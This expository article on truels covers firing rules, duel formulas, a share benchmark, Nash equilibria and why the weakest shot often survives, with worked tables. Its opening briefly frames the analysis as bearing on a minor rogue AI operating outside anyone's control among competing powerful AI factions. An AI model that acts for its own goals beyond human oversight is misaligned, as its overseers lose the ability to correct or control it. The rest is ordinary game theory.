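# Truels and multi-faction contests in which the weakest player survives

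## What a truel is and how to measure a player's advantage

A truel is a contest among three players, each of whom can try to eliminate one opponent at a time. It is usually described as a gunfight, but the players can also be firms, political candidates or armies. Each player has a fixed probability of eliminating the opponent it aims at, called its marksmanship. Truels interest game theorists because in many versions the worst shot is the most likely to be the last one standing, since the two better shots fire at each other. If this pattern held outside the game, it would matter wherever a weak party faces strong ones that are also each other's rivals. The old example is a small state between two great powers, and a newer one is a minor rogue AI (an AI system that acts for its own goals outside anyone's control) in a world where several powerful AI factions compete.

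The best-known truel is "The Three-Cornered Duel" in Frederick Mosteller's *Fifty Challenging Problems in Probability*, which the blog post *The Good, the Bad and the Weird* (2013) quotes. Three people with pistols take turns firing in a fixed order. The first hits the target with probability 0.3, the second never misses, and the third hits with probability 0.5. All three know these probabilities. A player who is hit drops out, and the firing continues until only one remains. The problem is to find the first shooter's best strategy.

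In Mosteller's solution, the 0.3 shooter is more likely to survive than the 0.5 shooter, despite being the least accurate of the three. That result depends heavily on details such as who fires first. In a 1997 survey summarised in *Truel in the Sun* (2020), the game theorists D. Marc Kilgour and Steven Brams concluded that "optimal play can be very sensitive to slight changes in the rules". One therefore has to specify the rules of a truel before asking who wins.

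### The rules that define a version

Nearly all versions share some assumptions. Amengual and Toral (2006), in *Truels, or the survival of the weakest*, list the main ones: a player's marksmanship is the same whoever the target is, each player chooses its own target, and (in the basic game) nobody makes pacts. Authors vary four other things.

Firing order matters most. In a random-order truel, a lottery picks the shooter from the survivors before each shot, so the same player may fire twice in a row. In a fixed-order truel, the players fire in a repeating sequence that skips anyone who has been eliminated. Many authors put the least accurate player first and the most accurate last, which partly compensates the least accurate player. In a simultaneous truel, all survivors fire at once in each round, and this is the only arrangement in which everyone can die.

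Players may have unlimited ammunition or a set number of bullets each. If ammunition is unlimited and every player must fire at someone on its turn, the fight is certain to end with one survivor. *Static Nuel Games with Terminal Payoff* (Mastrakoulis and Kehagias, 2024) proves this for any number of players. With limited bullets, two or three players may still be alive when the shooting stops, and a player who has run out no longer threatens anyone.

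Authors also differ on whether to allow abstention, which means deliberately missing or holding fire. Mastrakoulis and Kehagias forbid it, but Mosteller's solution depends on it.

Truels also differ in what the players want. In most of the literature, the sole survivor gets a prize of 1 and everyone else gets 0, so a peace that leaves all three alive is worth no more to a player than death. In *The simultaneous truel* (Kilgour, 1971), each player cares only about its own survival. With that goal and no other pressure to shoot, all three could hold fire forever without being any worse off. *Cooperative vs. Non-Cooperative Truels* (Bossert, Brams and Kilgour, 2000) uses goals that fall between these two. A player wants first to survive, then to have as few surviving opponents as possible, and if one opponent must survive, it has a preference about which. Somebody shoots in every version analysed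 under that ranking.

*The Good, the Bad and the Weird* criticizes Mosteller's puzzle for leaving the players' goals vague. Once players may miss on purpose, there are seven possible sets of survivors, and the puzzle gives no value to the ones with two or three people in them. Suppose the three accuracies were 0.98, 0.99 and 1. If the perfect shot killed one opponent, the other might shoot back and would almost certainly hit. Whether the perfect shot would fire therefore depends on how much a three-way tie is worth.

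### The duel at the end

A sequential truel that produces a winner ends in a duel between the last two players. Under the usual rules, the only sensible move in a duel is to shoot the other player, so the duelists have nothing to decide. Mastrakoulis and Kehagias therefore call the duel a game of chance.

Take the random-order duel first, between A with marksmanship a and B with marksmanship b. On any turn A is the shooter half the time, so A wins on that turn with probability a/2 and B wins with probability b/2. Otherwise nothing has changed and they draw lots again. Misses only prolong the fight, so A's overall chance of winning is

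a/(a+b).

In a fixed-order duel the players alternate. Ferguson, in *Choice of Weapons for the Truel*, derives the first shooter's chance, f, in one step. Let the first shooter have accuracy x and the second accuracy y. The first shooter wins at once with probability x. If both miss, which happens with probability (1−x)(1−y), they are back where they started and the first shooter's chance is f again. So f = x + (1−x)(1−y)f, which rearranges to

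f = x/(x+y−xy).

A player's chance of winning a duel depends on the firing order. Suppose a player with accuracy 0.3 faces one with accuracy 0.5. If they draw lots before each shot, the weaker player wins 37.5% of the time. If they alternate, the weaker player wins about 46% of the time when going first and about 23% when going second. Going first instead of second multiplies a player's chance by 1/(1−y), where y is the opponent's accuracy, so the advantage of going first is greatest against the best opponents. According to Amengual and Toral, a weaker player who fires first is likelier to win than the opponent only if the weaker player's accuracy, b, is greater than a/(1+a), where a is the opponent's accuracy. That threshold is 0.5 against a perfect shot and one third against a player with accuracy 0.5.

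### The share benchmark

To say that the weakest player does surprisingly well, one needs to know what would have been unsurprising. Toral and Amengual (2005), in *Distribution of winners in truel games*, supply a natural baseline. Suppose three players with marksmanship a, b and c fight a random-order truel and pick their targets at random, so that nobody singles out or spares anybody. Then A wins with probability

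a/(a+b+c),

and likewise for the others. Each player wins in proportion to its share, that is, its marksmanship divided by the total over all players. In contests between armies or companies, force or resources take the place of marksmanship.

The proof for three players adds the probabilities of the two ways A can win. With random aim, B drops out first with probability ½(a+c)/(a+b+c), because A and C each aim at B half the time. A then beats C in the final duel with probability a/(a+c). The factor a+c cancels in the product of these probabilities, leaving ½a/(a+b+c). The probability that C drops out first and A then beats B is the same, so A's share is a/(a+b+c). The same cancellation extends the result from three players to four, and so on, so the benchmark holds for a contest of any size. Toral and Amengual note that adding random shots into the air doesn't change the result, since such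 shots only delay the outcome.

"Better placed than its share" means winning more often than this formula gives, which is a weaker claim than being the favourite. In Mosteller's trio, the 0.3 shooter has a share of 0.3/1.8, or about 17%. If some version of the rules gave that player a 25% chance of winning, the player would be well above its share but still likely to lose.

The comparison needs care when the firing order is not random. Firing first helps a weak player even in a duel, where nobody has a choice of targets, so part of its success in a fixed-order truel may come from the order rather than from rivalry between the strong players. In a simultaneous truel everyone may die, so the three chances of winning can add up to less than one, even though the shares always add up to one.

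### Reaching the final duel and winning it

A player can beat its share by reaching the final duel more often or by doing better once it is there. The difference between the two is large even when everyone aims at random, in which case a player with share s reaches the final duel with probability (1+s)/2. For Mosteller's three accuracies, with the players shooting in random order, the figures are as follows.

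| Marksmanship | Share, and chance of winning | Chance of reaching the final duel | Chance of winning once there |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 56% | 78% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 64% | 43% |
| 0.3 | 17% | 58% | 29% |

The values in the third column differ little between players. A player with a share of only 1% would still reach the final duel slightly more than half the time, because somebody has to drop out first and random fire is nearly as likely to hit a strong player as a weak one. It would then almost always lose the duel, so outliving one of the stronger players is poor evidence that a weak player will win.

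Rivalry between stronger players can raise a weak player's chance of reaching the final duel, possibly to 100%, but it doesn't improve the weak player's aim. Even if nobody fired at the 0.3 shooter before the duel, that player would win at most 37.5% of random-order truels, and only 23% if the other finalist were always the perfect shot. Larger gains would require something else, such as a guaranteed first shot or an opponent weakened by earlier fighting.

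### From puzzle to theory

Frederick Marryat's 1836 novel *Mr. Midshipman Easy* includes a three-way gunfight in which each man aims at the next man round the circle. As a mathematical puzzle, the truel goes back at least to Hubert Phillips's *Question Time* of 1937, although later writers often credit Clark Kinnaird's *Encyclopedia of Puzzles and Pastimes* of 1946. *Kinnaird's truels*, an appendix on the game as a Markov chain, is named after him. Kinnaird's contestants drew lots for a firing order and then kept to it. According to Ferguson, authors customarily have the players shoot at each other's balloons because of Kinnaird. H. D. Larsen restated the problem as a dart game in the *American Mathematical Monthly* in 1948, and L. Moser solved it there.

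In a 1954 essay, "Does the Fittest Necessarily Survive?", the economist Martin Shubik introduced the random-order version of the puzzle and used it to ask what sort of individual does best when everyone acts alone. He also applied the game to elections and to relations between countries, and concluded that a weaker country can gain from a conflict between two stronger ones that fail to cooperate. The word "truel" came later, in a 1964 book.

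Kehagias (2023), in *On the Nash Equilibria of a Duel with Terminal Payoffs*, credits Kilgour with the first rigorous game-theoretic treatment of truels, in papers from the 1970s that covered first simultaneous and then sequential truels. In his 1971 paper, Kilgour found that in many cases the simultaneous truel has a single equilibrium, in which the worst shot is the most likely to survive. Dorraki, Allison and Abbott (2019), in *Truels and strategies for survival*, list later uses of the model in psychology, the spread of opinions, competition between firms and the study of natural populations. In their example from legal studies, if legislators help whoever looks weakest, the strongest party has a reason to hire lobbyists and present itself as the victim.

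### What counts as optimal play

Before Kilgour, people argued about the "optimal" strategy without defining it. Chow (1996), in *Archive discussion*, a post to an internet puzzle group, blamed this for much of the confusion. It is usually clear what "best strategy" means when two players want opposite things, but with three players, each one's best choice depends on what the other two do, and there may be no best strategy or more than one. Chow had found a 1973 paper by the computer scientist Donald Knuth which argued that everyone should pass if and only if there are exactly three players. Chow reported that Knuth, when asked, agreed that the paper was seriously flawed.

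The standard solution is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Mastrakoulis and Kehagias prove that at least one exists in their fixed-order game for any number of players, even if each player's choice may depend only on who is alive and whose turn it is. There can be more than one. Kehagias studies a duel in which both players may hold fire, a kill earns a reward and death brings a penalty. If the players ignore past moves, the only equilibrium is for both to shoot every time. If they can remember them, there may be a second equilibrium in which each holds fire until the other shoots and then shoots every time. For two players with accuracy 0.5, this second equilibrium exists if the penalty for death is more than two and a half times the reward for a kill.

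A Nash equilibrium can depend on a threat or promise that a player would not carry out when the time came. A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules this out, because each player's strategy must be its best choice from every point the game could reach, including points it never does reach. Bossert and colleagues find such equilibria by working backwards from the last shot. Suppose three players who never miss fire once each, in order. If both opponents are alive on the third player's turn, that player does better by eliminating one of them, since nobody has a bullet left to retaliate. A promise by the third player to spare them both is therefore not credible, and if the third player would shoot the second, the second uses its own turn to shoot the third.

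Amengual and Toral show how a Nash equilibrium can emerge in a random-order truel, with marksmanship 1 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.5 for C. At first, A and B both fire at C, and C fires at B. C then has a 7.2% chance of winning but can raise it to 8.5% by firing at A instead, so this is not an equilibrium. Once C has switched, B can raise its own chance of winning from 48.1% to 54.1% by also firing at A. A then does better by firing at B. Every player is now aiming at the stronger of its two opponents, and none can gain by switching again.

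## Why the two strongest target each other when firing order is random

In a random-order truel, every player does best to shoot at the more accurate of its two opponents. Call the players A, B and C, with marksmanship a > b > c, and suppose A is randomly chosen to shoot next. A is as likely to hit B as to hit C. If A misses, all three players remain and the next shooter is again chosen at random, so A's choice of target makes no difference. If A hits, A must duel the remaining opponent and would rather face C, so A shoots at B. B would also rather face C, so B shoots at A. C would rather face B than A, so C shoots at A too, which leaves nobody shooting at C.

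Game theorists call this the strongest-opponent strategy. As *Truel in the Sun* points out, the reasoning holds whatever the other two players do. It assumes, however, that they don't hold grudges. If an opponent would punish A for a near miss, missing would put A at greater risk, and such threats might sustain a truce.

Holding fire doesn't help anyone either. Archetti (2011), in *Survival of the Weakest in N-Person Duels and the Maintenance of Variation*, explains why for C, who might seem to have the most to gain from staying out of the fight. The best thing that can happen to C is a duel with B, and C brings that about by hitting A. Firing into the air merely repeats the three-way contest, which may still leave C facing A. (With a fixed firing order, a hit can hand the surviving opponent the next shot. A lottery gives C an even chance of it.)

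### The path to equilibrium

Amengual and Toral calculated each player's chance of winning for all eight combinations of targets, with accuracies of 1 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.5 for C.

| A aims at | B aims at | C aims at | A wins | B wins | C wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C | C | B | 58.0% | 34.8% | 7.2% |
| C | C | A | 43.4% | 48.1% | 8.5% |
| C | A | B | 38.6% | 40.7% | 20.7% |
| C | A | A | 24.2% | 54.1% | 21.8% |
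| B | C | B | 62.8% | 15.5% | 21.7% |
| B | C | A | 48.3% | 28.8% | 22.9% |
| B | A | B | 43.5% | 21.4% | 35.1% |
| B | A | A | 29.0% | 34.8% | 36.2% |

The revisions described earlier start in the top row and end in the bottom row, with C switching targets first, then B, then A. Amengual and Toral found that the players end up in the bottom row whichever row they start in and whatever order they revise in.

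The table also shows why the order doesn't matter. A does about 4.8 percentage points better by aiming at B instead of C, B gains about 6 points by aiming at A instead of C, and C gains about 1 point by aiming at A instead of B. Each gain is the same whatever the other two players do, so no player has to guess the others' targets.

Let S = a+b+c. Each player is equally likely to get the next shot, so A makes the first hit of the truel with probability a/S, which here is 1/2.3, or 43%. A's choice of target matters only in that case. A would then win 66.7% of duels against C but only 55.6% against B, so targeting B instead of C raises A's overall chance of winning by 43% of the 11.1-point difference, or 4.8 points.

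C's chance of winning is five times as high at the end of the path as at the start, but C's own change of target contributes only about 1 point of that. B's switch adds 13 points and A's adds 14. C does well because of decisions its opponents make for their own reasons. A ends with half the chance it started with, even though A's own switch helped it, and B finishes exactly where it began. (A and B would both do better if they agreed to keep shooting at C, which gives them a reason to seek a truce.)

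### The three winning probabilities

Under the strongest-opponent strategy, only A or B can drop out first. B drops out first if A lands the first hit, with probability a/S. A drops out first if B or C lands it, with probability (b+c)/S. Whoever is left fights C, and the duel formula does the rest:

- A wins only by eliminating B and then beating C. The probability is a/S × a/(a+c) = a²/(S(a+c)).
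- B wins only if A drops out first and B then beats C. The probability is (b+c)/S × b/(b+c) = b/S.
- C can win against either opponent. The probability is a/S × c/(a+c) + (b+c)/S × c/(b+c), which simplifies to c(2a+c)/(S(a+c)).

For accuracies of 1, 0.8 and 0.5, these give success probabilities of 0.290, 0.348 and 0.362, which match the bottom row of the table and rise as accuracy falls.

Ferguson's formula for C has 2a+b where it should have 2a+c. This must be a misprint, because the same note gives winning chances of 0.296, 0.333 and 0.370 for accuracies of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and those figures fit 2a+c. With 2a+b, C's chance would be 0.407 and the three chances would add up to more than 1. Archetti uses 2a+c, as do Toral and Amengual.

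Only the ratios between the accuracies affect each player's chance of winning. If everyone's accuracy fell by half, the truel would last longer but those chances would stay the same. Amengual and Toral (2005), in *A Markov chain analysis of truels*, use this to set a = 1 and study how the outcome varies with b and c. Using ratios is also convenient for contests between armies or companies, where the sides' strengths can be compared but there is no natural "probability of a hit".

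C's formula is an average of its chances in two duels. In the 1, 0.8, 0.5 example, C would win 33.3% of duels against A and 38.5% against B, and its overall chance of 36.2% lies between them. Hitting B by accident would lower C's chance to 33.3%, so C would be better off missing everybody. C's shooting in the three-way stage makes little difference to its success. Hitting A raises its chance by only about 2 points, and if C never fired before the final duel, it would still win 35.6% of the time.

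This analysis assumes that each player is equally likely to hit either opponent. In a real conflict the weakest party may be much easier to eliminate, which gives the others a reason to attack it. Suppose the three accuracies are halved to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25, and on one turn the shooter has an unusually clear shot at C. A, who hits B with probability 0.5, should shoot at C instead only if the chance of hitting C is above 0.71. B should keep shooting at A even if it were certain to hit C, because removing C would leave B in a duel with the strongest player.

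### Share times a multiplier

Dividing the three winning probabilities by the players' shares (a/S, b/S and c/S) gives a multiplier for each player:

- a/(a+c) for the strongest
- exactly 1 for the middle player
- (2a+c)/(a+c) for the weakest

The weakest player's multiplier can also be written as 1 + a/(a+c). The fraction a/(a+c) is close to 1/2 when C is nearly as good as A, and close to 1 when C is very weak, so C wins between 1.5 and 2 times its share. The multiplier doesn't depend on B's accuracy.

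Compared with their shares, A loses ac/(S(a+c)) and C gains the same amount. B breaks even because it reaches the final duel less often but always faces C there. With accuracies of 1, 0.8 and 0.5, B reaches the final duel 57% of the time, against 67% if everyone aimed at random, but it wins 62% of its final duels instead of 52%.

Here are the results with a random firing order for five sets of accuracies, including the set from Mosteller's puzzle (1, 0.5 and 0.3).

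| Accuracies of A, B, C | C's share | C's multiplier | A wins | B wins | C wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50, 0.49, 0.48 | 32.7% | 1.51 | 17.4% | 33.3% | 49.3% |
| 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 | 22.2% | 1.67 | 29.6% | 33.3% | 37.0% |
| 1, 0.8, 0.5 | 21.7% | 1.67 | 29.0% | 34.8% | 36.2% |
| 1, 0.5, 0.3 | 16.7% | 1.77 | 42.7% | 27.8% | 29.5% |
| 1, 0.8, 0.05 | 2.7% | 1.95 | 51.5% | 43.2% | 5.3% |

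The multiplier is largest when C is weakest, but the gain in percentage points is largest when the players are nearly equal. Ferguson notes that if the three accuracies differ only slightly, the best player wins about 1/6 of the time, the middle player about 1/3 and the worst about 1/2. Identical players aiming at random would each win 1/3 of the time, so a tiny known difference in skill makes the worst player about three times as likely to win as the best.

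I would be wary of that corner of the theory if the players had any doubt about the ranking.

With accuracies of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.48, A raises its chance of winning by less than 0.2 percentage points by aiming at B instead of C. Contestants who can only estimate each other's strength could easily disagree about who is strongest. The more evenly they divide their shots between opponents, the closer each contestant's chance of winning comes to its share of the total accuracy.

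### When the weakest player is the favourite

To be the favourite, C has to be likelier to win than A and likelier to win than B. Comparing C's formula with A's, the common factors cancel and leave c(2a+c) > a². Solving this gives

c > (√2 − 1)a ≈ 0.414a.

Comparing C with B gives

b < c(2a+c)/(a+c).

In other words, B's accuracy must be less than C's accuracy times C's multiplier. Archetti states the same two conditions slightly differently.

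Suppose a = 1. If c is below 0.414, C is never the favourite. If c is above about 0.618, C is the favourite for any b between c and 1. Between those two values of c, whether C is the favourite depends on b. With c = 0.5, for example, C is the favourite if b is below 0.833, and B is the favourite if b is above 0.833.

Under these conditions, C needs a share of at least about 19.5% to win as often as each opponent. At that minimum, c = 0.414 and b = 0.707, so C's share is 0.414/2.121, and all three players win exactly a third of the time. A player with a smaller share can still win a higher percentage of truels than its share, but it can't be the most likely winner. For example, Mosteller's 0.3 shooter has a share of 16.7% and wins 29.5% of random-order truels, more than the 0.5 shooter but far less than the perfect shot.

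The weakest player is the favourite in a sizeable minority of random-order truels. Amengual and Toral mapped the possible values of b and c and found that A is the favourite over a larger area than either B or C. According to the formulas, if three accuracies are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the best shot is the favourite in about 52% of cases, the worst in 28% and the middle one in 19%.

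Toral and Amengual reached a compatible result by imagining a large competition that draws groups of three at random from a population with every level of skill. Even when everyone targets their strongest opponent, players who never miss win more often than players at any other level. They do worse against two opponents of similar ability, but they often meet opponents who are much weaker.

### Whether it pays to be a worse shot

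C benefits from being the weakest of the three, but better aim still raises its chance of winning as long as it stays in last place. Its chance falls when it overtakes another player. Suppose A has accuracy 0.5 and B has 0.25. With accuracy 0.24, C wins 41% of the time. If C improves to 0.26, it becomes the middle player and A's target, and wins only 26% of the time. Its chance rises again to almost 40% as its accuracy approaches A's, then drops to 27% when it passes A and both opponents target it.

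Ferguson lets the players choose their own accuracies, one after another, before the truel begins. The first player picks 0.5, the second picks 1, and the third picks a value just under 0.5, choosing to be the weakest by as small a margin as possible. The three players' chances of winning are 1/4, 1/3 and 5/12 respectively.

Archetti applies the same logic to evolution. Suppose nearly all the animals in a population have fighting skill c, a rare mutant has a higher skill a, and the animals always fight in threes. The two ordinary animals both attack the mutant. To win, the mutant must land the first hit, with probability a/(a+2c), and then win the duel, with probability a/(a+c). An ordinary animal wins a third of its fights, and the mutant wins more often only if its skill is more than 2c. Small improvements would die out, so fighting ability could never evolve gradually.

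Archetti finds this conclusion disturbing and looks for what the model leaves out. One possible omission is that many fights involve only two animals. Greater skill is an advantage in a duel, so the weaker type's advantage depends on how often a third party is present, even when all players choose their targets perfectly. With skills of 1 and 0.8, a population of the stronger type can keep out the weaker type as long as fewer than a third of all fights are three-way.

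### A very weak third player

The case with accuracies of 1, 0.8 and 0.05 is the most relevant to a minor party among great powers. C has 2.7% of the total marksmanship and wins only 5.3% of the time, even though its multiplier of 1.95 is close to the maximum.

C always reaches the final duel, because A and B shoot only at each other during the three-way stage. It meets A 54% of the time and wins 4.8% of those duels, and it meets B 46% of the time and wins 5.9%, for an overall success rate of 5.3%. If everyone had aimed at random, C would have reached the final duel only 51% of the time, but it would still have won 5.3% of the duels it reached. Because A and B target each other, C is almost twice as likely to reach the duel, but its chance of winning there barely changes.

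If everyone aimed at random, C would need an accuracy of 0.1 instead of 0.05 to have the same 5.3% chance of winning. C therefore benefits about as much from having two strong opponents who fight each other as it would from doubling its accuracy.

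## Fixed firing order, deliberate misses and simultaneous fire

C does best to shoot at A when the firing order is random, but with a fixed order C should often miss on purpose. A player who eliminates an opponent has used its turn, so the remaining opponent shoots first in the final duel. Shooting first is valuable to a weak player, and C can secure it by missing until A or B eliminates the other.

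### Solving the classic puzzle

Suppose A never misses, B hits half the time and C hits 30% of the time. C fires first, then B, then A, and the sequence repeats.

If all three players are alive on A's turn, A eliminates one opponent for certain, faces one shot from the other, and wins if that shot misses. C would miss 70% of the time and B only 50%, so A eliminates B. B therefore has one chance to save itself, and it fires at A because A would still shoot B if B eliminated C instead.

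That leaves C's first shot, for which there are three options:

- C can fire into the air. Half the time B hits A, and C opens a duel with B that it wins 46.2% of the time. The other half of the time B misses, A eliminates B, and C gets one shot at A, which hits 30% of the time. C's overall chance is 38.1%.
- C can fire at A. If it misses (70%), it is in the same position as if it had fired into the air. If it hits (30%), B opens the duel and C wins only 23.1% of the time. C's overall chance is 33.6%.
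- C can fire at B. Hitting B is fatal, because A shoots next and never misses. C's overall chance is 26.7%.

So C fires into the air and wins with probability 0.381, against 0.269 for B and 0.350 for A. C is the favourite despite having only 17% of the total marksmanship. If C fired at A instead, B would benefit most, and its chance of winning would rise to 0.419.

In Mosteller's own version, the perfect shot (A) fires second and the 0.5 shooter (B) third. C should still miss on purpose, which gives it a 30% chance of winning instead of the 27.9% it would get by firing at A. But A now shoots before B, so B never wins and A wins the other 70% of the time, twice as often as when B shoots before A.

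Other accuracies can make the advantage of missing larger. In *Quantum two and three person duels*, Flitney and Abbott consider a truel in which C hits one time in three, B two times in three and A always, with C firing first and A last. C wins 31.2% of the time by firing at A and 39.7% by missing on purpose, in which case A wins only 22%.

### When the weakest player should shoot

Keep A as a perfect shot, with C firing first and A last, but let b and c vary. If C eliminates A, B opens the duel, and C's chance of winning is

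(1−b) × c/(b+c−bc).

If A is still alive after C's turn, C's chance is

b × c/(b+c−bc) + (1−b)c.

The first term covers the case where B hits A, and the second the case where B misses and C gets a single shot at A. C should shoot at A only if eliminating A gives it a better chance than leaving A alive. Dividing both expressions by c and rearranging gives

b < (1−c)(1−b)².

The right-hand side can't exceed (1−b)², so C never shoots at A if b is greater than (3−√5)/2, or about 0.382. If b is below about 0.318, C always shoots at A, given that c < b. Between those values, C's choice depends on c. With b = 0.35, for example, C should shoot at A only if c is below 0.17.

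When B is a poor shot, C helps B against A, because B would otherwise probably miss and leave C facing a perfect shot. C is better off going second in a duel with B. Once B has a reasonable chance against A, C can wait.

Toral and Amengual give a condition that covers any accuracy for A, reproducing a result that Kilgour obtained in the 1970s. C should shoot at A only if

a²(1−b)²(1−c) > b²c + ab(1−bc).

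This result depends on the accuracies themselves, whereas the results for a random firing order depend only on their ratios. If all three players in the classic puzzle were a tenth as accurate (0.1, 0.05 and 0.03), C should shoot at A. When most shots miss, going first in the duel gives little advantage, and C's chances depend mainly on which opponent it faces.

The weakest player in a fixed-order truel can do better by firing while both opponents remain, although Ferguson states that this player never fires until somebody else has dropped out. With accuracies of 1, 0.3 and 0.2 for A, B and C, C wins 28.5% of the time by shooting at A and 27.6% by missing.

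C can also benefit from giving up the first shot. *Game of the truel* (Xu, 2012) considers whether the two weaker players might both want to swap turns, and sometimes they would. With accuracies of 1, 0.4 and 0.2, letting B fire first raises B's chance of survival from 24.6% to 33.8% and C's from 27.4% to 27.8%, because C then has to shoot at A only if B has missed.

### How much a fixed order helps

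The table shows the results when C fires first and A last, using mostly the same accuracies as before.

| Accuracies of A, B, C | C's first shot | A wins | B wins | C wins | C's multiplier | C wins with random order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50, 0.49, 0.48 | Into the air | 12.0% | 22.8% | 65.2% | 2.00 | 49.3% |
| 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 | Into the air | 19.0% | 30.9% | 50.1% | 2.26 | 37.0% |
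| 1, 0.8, 0.5 | Into the air | 10.0% | 35.6% | 54.4% | 2.50 | 36.2% |
| 1, 0.5, 0.3 | Into the air | 35.0% | 26.9% | 38.1% | 2.28 | 29.5% |
| 1, 0.3, 0.2 | At A | 44.8% | 26.7% | 28.5% | 2.14 | 24.4% |
| 1, 0.8, 0.05 | Into the air | 19.0% | 75.1% | 5.9% | 2.20 | 5.3% |

C does better than with a random order in every row, but a very weak C still wins very rarely. When c is close to zero and A is a perfect shot, C's chance of winning is about (2−b)c and its share is about c/(1+b). The multiplier is therefore

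(2−b)(1+b) = 2 + b − b²,

which is never less than 2 and peaks at 2.25 when b is 0.5. The same limits apply if A sometimes misses. If A fires before B, the multiplier is lower: for a very weak C and a perfect A it is only 1+b.

Most of this advantage comes from the rivalry between A and B, and little from the firing order. If everyone aimed at random but still fired in the order C, B, A, a very weak C would have a multiplier between 1 and 1.125, exactly half as large. In the classic puzzle, random aim would give C a 16.8% chance of winning, almost the same as its share of 16.7%.

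Drawing lots for the order before the first shot removes B's guaranteed turn ahead of A. For accuracies of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, Ferguson gives A, B and C winning chances of 0.332, 0.185 and 0.483 respectively. C fires into the air until A or B is gone, so the draw affects the chances only through which of those two fires first. If A does, A wins 47% of the time, B 6% and C 46%. If B does, A wins 19%, B 31% and C 50%, so the draw makes little difference to C.

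B does much worse here than with a lottery before every shot, which would give it a 33% chance. If B survives the fight with A, C then gets the first shot at B. A has the same problem, but A also benefits because C no longer shoots at A while all three are alive.

With a fixed firing order, perfect marksmanship can no longer be assumed to be the best skill level. When the weakest of each three players fires first and the strongest last, the most common winners in Toral and Amengual's random-draw competition have an accuracy of about 0.57.

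### Simultaneous fire

In Kilgour's simultaneous truel, where nobody may hold fire, A and B can eliminate each other in the same round, leaving C the winner without a final duel.

Suppose the accuracies of A, B and C are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 and ammunition is unlimited. The strongest-opponent strategy, in which A shoots at B while B and C shoot at A, is then an equilibrium. A and B both drop out in the first round 54% of the time. Overall, C is the sole survivor 61% of the time, A 21% and B 10%, and nobody survives the remaining 8%. C's chance of winning is nearly five times its share of the three players' combined accuracy, which is one eighth.

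The next table compares C's chances under the three firing rules, first with those accuracies and then with every accuracy divided by ten.

| Firing rule | C wins with 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 | C wins with 0.08, 0.06, 0.02 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random order | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Fixed order, weakest first | 27.5% | 22.7% |
| Simultaneous | 61.1% | 24.5% |

When most shots miss, the firing rule hardly matters. When most shots hit, simultaneous fire removes the limit of roughly twice its share that otherwise holds for a very weak player. As c approaches zero, C's chance of winning approaches

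ab/(a+b−ab),

which is the probability that A and B eventually eliminate each other in the same round. It doesn't depend on C's accuracy at all. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.6 it is 52%, and with 0.08 and 0.06 it is 3.6%. For a very weak party to do this well, the two strong ones must each be able to destroy the other in a single exchange, and neither can be able to prevent the return shot.

Under simultaneous fire, shooting at the strongest opponent is not always an equilibrium. When A, B and C have accuracies of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, B can raise its chance of winning from 7.56% to 7.62% by shooting at C for one round. C is shooting at A, so B's shot at A may be wasted. If B hits C while C hits A, B can win outright. Kilgour's finding that the worst shot has the best chance of survival therefore holds in many cases but not all.

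Bossert and colleagues study players who never miss. Since skill can't determine whom these players target, the study assumes that each player has an antagonist, the opponent it would rather see eliminated. In a single-round simultaneous truel, there is always an equilibrium in which the players shoot in a circle and everybody dies. If one player is nobody's antagonist, there is also an equilibrium in which that player fires into the air and the other two eliminate each other.

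With more than one round, nobody survives in equilibrium. Any two players left after a round would shoot each other in the next, so a player who is about to die can hold fire and leave its killer and the third player to kill each other. It has a reason to do so only because Bossert and colleagues assume that a dying player prefers no survivors to a surviving opponent. If dying players did not care who survived, the player who was nobody's antagonist could still win.

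Bossert and colleagues themselves doubt that players would reach this outcome without communicating, since they would have to coordinate on shooting in a circle. If players 1 and 2 both shot player 3 while player 3 shot player 2, player 1 would survive alone. (If the players can communicate, they might also agree not to shoot.)

### Rounds and ammunition

Shooting at the strongest opponent makes sense only if a duel may follow. Suppose the players in the classic puzzle have one bullet each and fire in order, weakest first. If A is still alive when its turn comes, neither opponent has a bullet left, so B is no more dangerous to A than C is. Flitney and Abbott assume that A then tosses a coin to choose between them. C fires into the air and B fires at A, so B and C each survive 75% of the time and A survives 50%. C no longer has an advantage over B, although A is still the worst off.

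When three perfect shots fire in turn for one round, two usually survive, because player 1 fires into the air and player 2 shoots player 3. The exception is when players 2 and 3 both have player 1 as their antagonist. Player 2 would then let player 3 shoot player 1, so player 1 shoots its own antagonist and is killed by the other opponent.

With two or more rounds there is exactly one survivor, and all the shooting happens in the first two rounds. A player who is nobody's antagonist always wins, much as the worst shot in other truels benefits from being nobody's first target. If instead player 1's antagonist is player 2, player 2's is player 3, and player 3's is player 1, then player 3 wins when the number of rounds is even and player 1 wins when it is odd.

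Working backwards shows that the winner depends on the number of rounds. In a two-round truel, player 1 will die whatever it does, so it shoots player 2, and player 3 shoots player 1 and wins. In a three-round truel, if nobody fired in the first round, the players would be in that two-round truel and player 3 would win. Player 2 would die either way but prefers player 1 as the winner, so it shoots player 3 in the first round. Player 1 then shoots player 2. Brams and Kilgour (1998) call this dependence the parity problem in *Backward induction is not robust*. It makes precise predictions hard to trust whenever the players might miscount the rounds.

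Brams and Kilgour found that players shoot from the start if there is a maximum number of rounds, but may never shoot if there isn't, even though the truel is certain to end at some point. Flitney and Abbott describe the same stalemate among perfect shots who fire in turn. Nobody wants to shoot first, because whoever eliminates an opponent becomes the remaining player's target.

Kilgour and Brams drew similar conclusions in their 1997 survey, which *Truel in the Sun* quotes. They considered some results robust even though outcomes are generally sensitive to the rules, including that the best shot is in a weak position and that pacts are fragile. They also concluded that unlimited ammunition can make cooperation more stable, and that an indefinite number of rounds can deter players "from trying to get the last shot". These effects require players who value survival even if their opponents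 also survive. In the classic puzzle, only a sole survivor wins anything, so unlimited ammunition gives A and B no reason to stop shooting.

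## When the two strongest spare each other and attack the weakest

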